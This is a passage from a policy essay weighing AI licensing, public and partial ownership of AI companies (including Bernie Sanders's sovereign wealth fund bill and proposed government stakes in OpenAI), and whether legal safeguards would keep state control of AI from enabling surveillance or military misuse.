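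Licensing alone would probably expand the state's power over AI more than it would limit it. That may be worth accepting to prevent a pandemic, but it makes licensing a poor way to protect people from the police.

### Competition, research and open models

Licences tend to favour companies that can afford them. If tests and audits cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, and one with $50 million would spend 20%. The secrecy of the June framework adds to this advantage. Only a handful of companies attended the briefing on it, according to Fortune (2026). Open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

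Regulators can also end up protecting the companies they oversee. R Street cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines' routes and fares. Alfred Kahn, the economist who ran it in the late 1970s, concluded that the only effective remedy was to abolish it. Defenders of licensing can answer that bills with a revenue threshold exempt small companies. That exemption makes sense only while small companies can't build dangerous models, and Barnett's figures suggest that this may not last.

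Licensing could also slow research. A 30-day test is short, but it also delays the people who would use a model to repair security flaws. Restrictions by nationality are worse, because they can lock out the foreign researchers a company needs to fix the fault. But the Fable episode, in which a letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, also supports a proper licensing law, because companies could plan for a known deadline far more easily than for an unexpected letter.

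Open models are the hardest problem for any licence. An American licence would not cover Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that was one of those to match Fable's demonstration. The R Street Institute, in its criticism of the Fable order, points out that export controls need physical goods that inspectors can count, which software lacks. Barnett proposes controlling the chips, which a few factories make and large data centres hold. Governments would move every sizeable group of AI chips into monitored data centres, check what ran there and restrict some research. This might work for a while, but it would give governments extraordinary knowledge of and control over private computing. Barnett also expects states to resist inspections of their military data centres, so the state's own AI would be among the hardest to check.

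Supporters of licensing often compare AI with nuclear power, where licensing is strict and widely accepted. The comparison is less encouraging for people worried about government use of AI, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian power stations but not the Navy's reactors. No outside regulator licensed the plants that made plutonium for American bombs either, and one of them, Hanford in Washington State, became one of the most contaminated places in the country.

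Drug licensing is a better model for police software than for chatbots. American regulators approve a medicine for a stated use after trials of that use, which is hard to copy for a chatbot that can do thousands of things but easier for a face-search program that does one. A regulator could require the program's maker to show how often it misidentifies an innocent person when the picture is dark and the culprit isn't in the database, and could withdraw approval if wrongful arrests followed.

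## Public ownership of AI companies

A regulator that issues licences can only permit or forbid what a company proposes. An owner can decide what the company builds, who runs it and who may buy from it, so public ownership could give the state more control over AI than any licence would. How much more depends on the arrangement, and people use the word "nationalisation" for several that have little in common:

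| Arrangement | Who gets the profits | Who votes | Who runs the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive shares | The public gets its portion | Private owners | Private managers |
| Voting shares | The public gets its portion | The state and private owners | Managers who answer to both |
| Golden share | Private owners | Private owners, but the state can veto certain decisions | Private managers |
| Full nationalisation | The state | The state | Public officials |
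| Publicly built model | The state, if there are any | The state | A public laboratory |
| "Soft nationalisation" | Private owners | Private owners | Private managers, on terms the state sets through contracts and rules |

A government can have control over a company without sharing in its profits. The US government's golden share in US Steel pays nothing, yet the Trump administration used it to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to the R Street Institute.

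### Bernie Sanders's bill

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would cover companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, large AI models or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue new shares until the federal government held half of every class. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and an investor's 10% stake would fall to 5%. Founders could not keep control through shares with extra votes, because the government would get half of those too.

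A seven-member commission inside the Treasury would vote the shares and put as many directors on each board as it could. The commission would hold half the votes, so neither it nor the other shareholders combined could outvote the other side. Its directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even if private shareholders lost money.

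Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. That comes to $350 billion a year. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders said the money would come from company dividends but acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable. Private investors would own the other half of the shares, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion. The fund could not sell shares to make up a shortfall, so lower dividends would mean smaller payments.

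Roll Call thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. In mid-August, the bill had one sponsor and was still in the Senate Finance Committee, according to BillTrack50's page on the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026).

### The White House talks

On 5 June, President Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI's Sam Altman had already been pitching a government stake to officials in private, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). In early July, Deutscher (2026) wrote in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* that the stake could reportedly be 5%. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake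 by then, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

By early July, one company had made an offer, but there was no deal. The Center Square reported that in June there was no federal wealth fund to hold the shares, although Trump had signed an order in February 2025 about creating one.

The sums are much smaller than in Bernie Sanders's bill. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion, or about $150 for each American. Whether the shares would come with votes or a veto matters more to anyone worried about state power.

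### Taking over companies that fail

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want to go further, but only if investors lose faith in the companies. In their August 2026 essay, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, they propose splitting each company in two. Its researchers would work in something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. Its data centres would become utilities under local or regional ownership, like public water or electricity companies. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and staff would earn civil-service pay.

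The proposal appears in an essay, not a bill, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has failed. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic was on course for its first profitable quarter in June, though OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders expect democratic oversight to make the models more open and more responsive to the public, but they don't discuss whether the police or the armed forces could use the models. The national laboratories are not a reassuring precedent on this point, because three of the best known, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, work mainly on nuclear weapons.

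### If the Pentagon asked again

In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) ask how the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon would have gone if the government had also been a major shareholder.

If the government had held a passive 5% stake in Anthropic, the company could still have refused the Pentagon's terms. The government would have had slightly more to lose by punishing it, but not enough to matter. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion and the blacklisting cut that by 5%, the government's stake would lose $2.5 billion in value. Huddleston and DeHaven worry more about favouritism. A regulator may hesitate to enforce a rule that lowers the value of the government's shares, and a purchasing office may prefer a company that the government partly owns.

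Public voting shares could be used to restrain the government's use of AI or to expand it. Bernie Sanders wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful AI. A commission that opposed mass surveillance could try to block it at every large AI company, whereas Anthropic could refuse only for itself. This is the best argument for public ownership as a check on the state. But a commission that sided with the Pentagon could use the same votes to push for a chief executive who accepted "all lawful uses".

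The bill doesn't restrict sales to police or armed forces, and it does little to steer the commission towards refusing them. Its goals don't mention civil liberties but do include "public safety", which people can invoke as easily for surveillance as against it. One commissioner must have experience in privacy, and another must represent "public safety or national security interests". The bill also bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate competing companies, so a supplier might challenge a common ban on surveillance sales. The commission would publish its votes, but its annual report on what its directors did could leave out anything that other laws keep secret, such as a classified contract.

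Under full nationalisation, an AI supplier could no longer refuse to work with the Pentagon, because both would be part of the government. Employees could still resign, but federal employees may not strike. In return, the public would gain some legal protection. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment binds Amtrak, the passenger railway, because the government created it and has permanent power to appoint most of its directors. A state AI company set up in the same way could not censor its users as freely as a private one can.

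### Profit, fairness and private data

Supporters also hope that public owners would care less about profit. That could make chatbots safer, since a company that needs subscribers has a reason to build a chatbot that flatters them. Weaker profit motives would probably have less effect on military use, since the Pentagon agreement that Anthropic risked was worth up to $200 million, less than half a per cent of the company's annualised revenue of about $47 billion. A fund expected to pay everyone $1,000 a year would also have a reason to favour profit.

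*Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI*, in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues that executives who predict their products will destroy huge numbers of jobs can hardly complain if the public takes part of their companies. Huddleston and DeHaven answer that taking half of a company's stock without compensation would probably be unconstitutional, whether or not Congress calls it a tax. Jacobin's fairness argument may justify taking money from the owners, but it doesn't show that the state can safely take the voting rights that come with the stock.

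Huddleston and DeHaven also ask whether ownership could give agencies a new way to get people's data without a warrant. A passive shareholder has no right to read customers' conversations. A director can see far more of a company's records, and a government that owned a chatbot outright would already hold the conversations. The Privacy Act lets one federal agency give records to another for law enforcement if the other asks in writing. Other laws might still require a warrant for private messages, but Congress should settle whether they do before it buys a chatbot company.

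Neither public nor private ownership has reliably protected messages from intelligence agencies. From the 1950s to 1973, the CIA secretly opened more than 215,000 letters with the help of the state-run postal service. Until 1975, three private telegraph companies secretly gave the NSA copies of international telegrams.

### One national project

The danger grows if the state merges the leading companies into one. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, have also examined whether the United States should centralise its most advanced AI work. A single project would have no domestic rivals, so it could more easily slow down to fix a safety problem, and the government could help protect it from theft. But it might provoke China to speed up its own AI development, and it would be a more attractive target for spies. They tentatively conclude that centralising would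 be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate so much power.

This argument fits the earlier worry about secret loyalties. If five companies supply the government and someone corrupts one model, engineers can use the other four to look for the fault. With one national model, outsiders may have no comparable model to test it with, and a hidden flaw would affect every agency that uses it.

Crews argues in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* that the problem starts when the government is at once a company's military partner, regulator, customer and shareholder, well before any merger. He considers AI "aligned with political power" the greatest danger. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalisation could bring America a Chinese-style social credit system. The R Street Institute expects government owners, like captured regulators,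 to shield companies from competitors, which would leave the public with fewer alternatives to a model the state controls.

These critics are right that combining the roles is dangerous, but the government already holds three of the four. It put heavy pressure on Anthropic without owning any of its shares.

### A public model alongside private ones

A government could build its own model without taking over AI companies. In their 2023 essay *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed that federal agencies develop models for anyone to use. The state would not need to own chip factories or data centres. They accepted that a public model might be worse and improve more slowly, and that the US government is not perfectly transparent or perfectly safe with people's data.

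Switzerland has such a model. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, along with its weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and details of its training data. Outsiders can therefore inspect it in ways they cannot inspect the version of Grok on the Pentagon's classified networks. They can also keep using their copies if a later government changes the official version.

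Private companies can still refuse government work when there is a public model, but the state then has a supplier of its own. If the model is open, users can also retrain it to remove its refusals. The Swiss approach therefore does more to help the public scrutinize AI than to restrain its use. The state would gain little power from a public model if it could already download a better open one from a private company, but much more if it built a frontier model and kept it secret.

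### Control without ownership

The US government may get most of the control it wants over AI companies without buying them. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an article in the American University in Cairo's journal, the Cairo Review, predicts that the United States will tighten its control in stages. The government would first demand information through reports and tests, then set conditions on who can use a model, and then draw the companies into classified work and claim priority over their computing power. It would take over a company only if those measures failed or a crisis struck, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

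China's government has less reason to seize its AI companies because it already steers them through registration rules, state purchasing and access to computing power. A takeover could also drive away the researchers who make the companies valuable. The Cairo Review concludes that China is further from formally nationalising its AI companies than many Americans assume, but closer to controlling them in practice than the United States is.

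It also finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in their country's military industry, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA. This may overstate the contrast, since an American official told Reuters in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek was helping China's military. But private ownership has not kept American models out of military and intelligence work.

Under soft nationalisation, a company can still refuse and sue, as Anthropic did, but in other ways the arrangement is less accountable than Bernie Sanders's plan. His commissioners would need Senate confirmation and have to publish their votes. Neither requirement applied when the Commerce Department sent the letter that took Fable 5 offline.

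### Would the safeguards hold?

Under the Sanders bill, a president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down the same protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (National Constitution Center, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The ruling applies to multi-member agencies that exercise executive power, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*. A commission that votes the government's shares would probably count as such an agency, so a president could dismiss members for blocking a surveillance contract.

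Other protections might survive. Replacements would need Senate confirmation, and no more than four of the seven commissioners could belong to one party. But the president would choose them from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, who may both be allies of the president.

The Federal Reserve, which sets US interest rates, shows that a public body can keep some independence. The Supreme Court let Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, stay in office while she fights Trump's attempt to remove her, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence*. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the Court had never before upheld an injunction against a president's removal of an executive officer, the ABA Journal reports.

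An AI commission might not get the same treatment. In 2025 the Court called the Federal Reserve a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" with a distinct history. Its seven governors also serve staggered 14-year terms, so a president normally fills only two seats in a four-year term. The AI commissioners would serve five-year terms that the bill doesn't stagger, so one president could choose all seven. Even the Federal Reserve has come under pressure, as when Richard Nixon pushed its chairman to keep interest rates low before the 1972 election.

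A charter could forbid a state-owned company to work on surveillance or weapons. Norway's experience suggests such a rule may not last once following it becomes expensive. Its oil fund, a passive investor in thousands of companies, has ethical rules that exclude some arms makers and firms that contribute to serious abuses. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended new exclusions while it reviewed the rules, because the government feared the fund would have to sell its large holdings in companies such as Amazon and Microsoft over their work for Israel. A fund that held only AI companies would face that problem with all its holdings.

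Keeping the company away from the defence ministry would not be enough either. In 1947 a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over America's nuclear programme from the Army. The stockpile still grew from about a dozen bombs to more than 31,000 in twenty years, because the president wanted them. The commission also promoted nuclear power while regulating its safety, and Congress split it up in 1974 partly because those roles conflicted. That conflict supports Cato's warning about a regulator that also owns shares.

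Non-voting shares are the simplest safeguard, because they leave the state no votes to misuse. The economist Dean Baker has proposed that companies give the government such shares in place of corporate tax. The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, whose work inspired the Sanders bill, prefer shares with limited voting power. They argue that a tax passed by Congress would be more transparent than Trump's deals with individual companies. They have a fair point about how the state gets its shares, but such a tax wouldn't restrain a later president who controls the votes.

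Avi-Yonah, a tax scholar at the University of Michigan, argues in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that AI is dangerous enough to justify more government control, through a golden share and regulation like that of a public utility. He thinks voters would blame a government that owned part of a company for the harm the company's AI did. That might make officials more careful, but it would also give them another reason to hide mistakes. A golden share could be safer if its terms limited the government's veto to named dangers, such as releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons, and gave officials no say over the company's contracts with the state.
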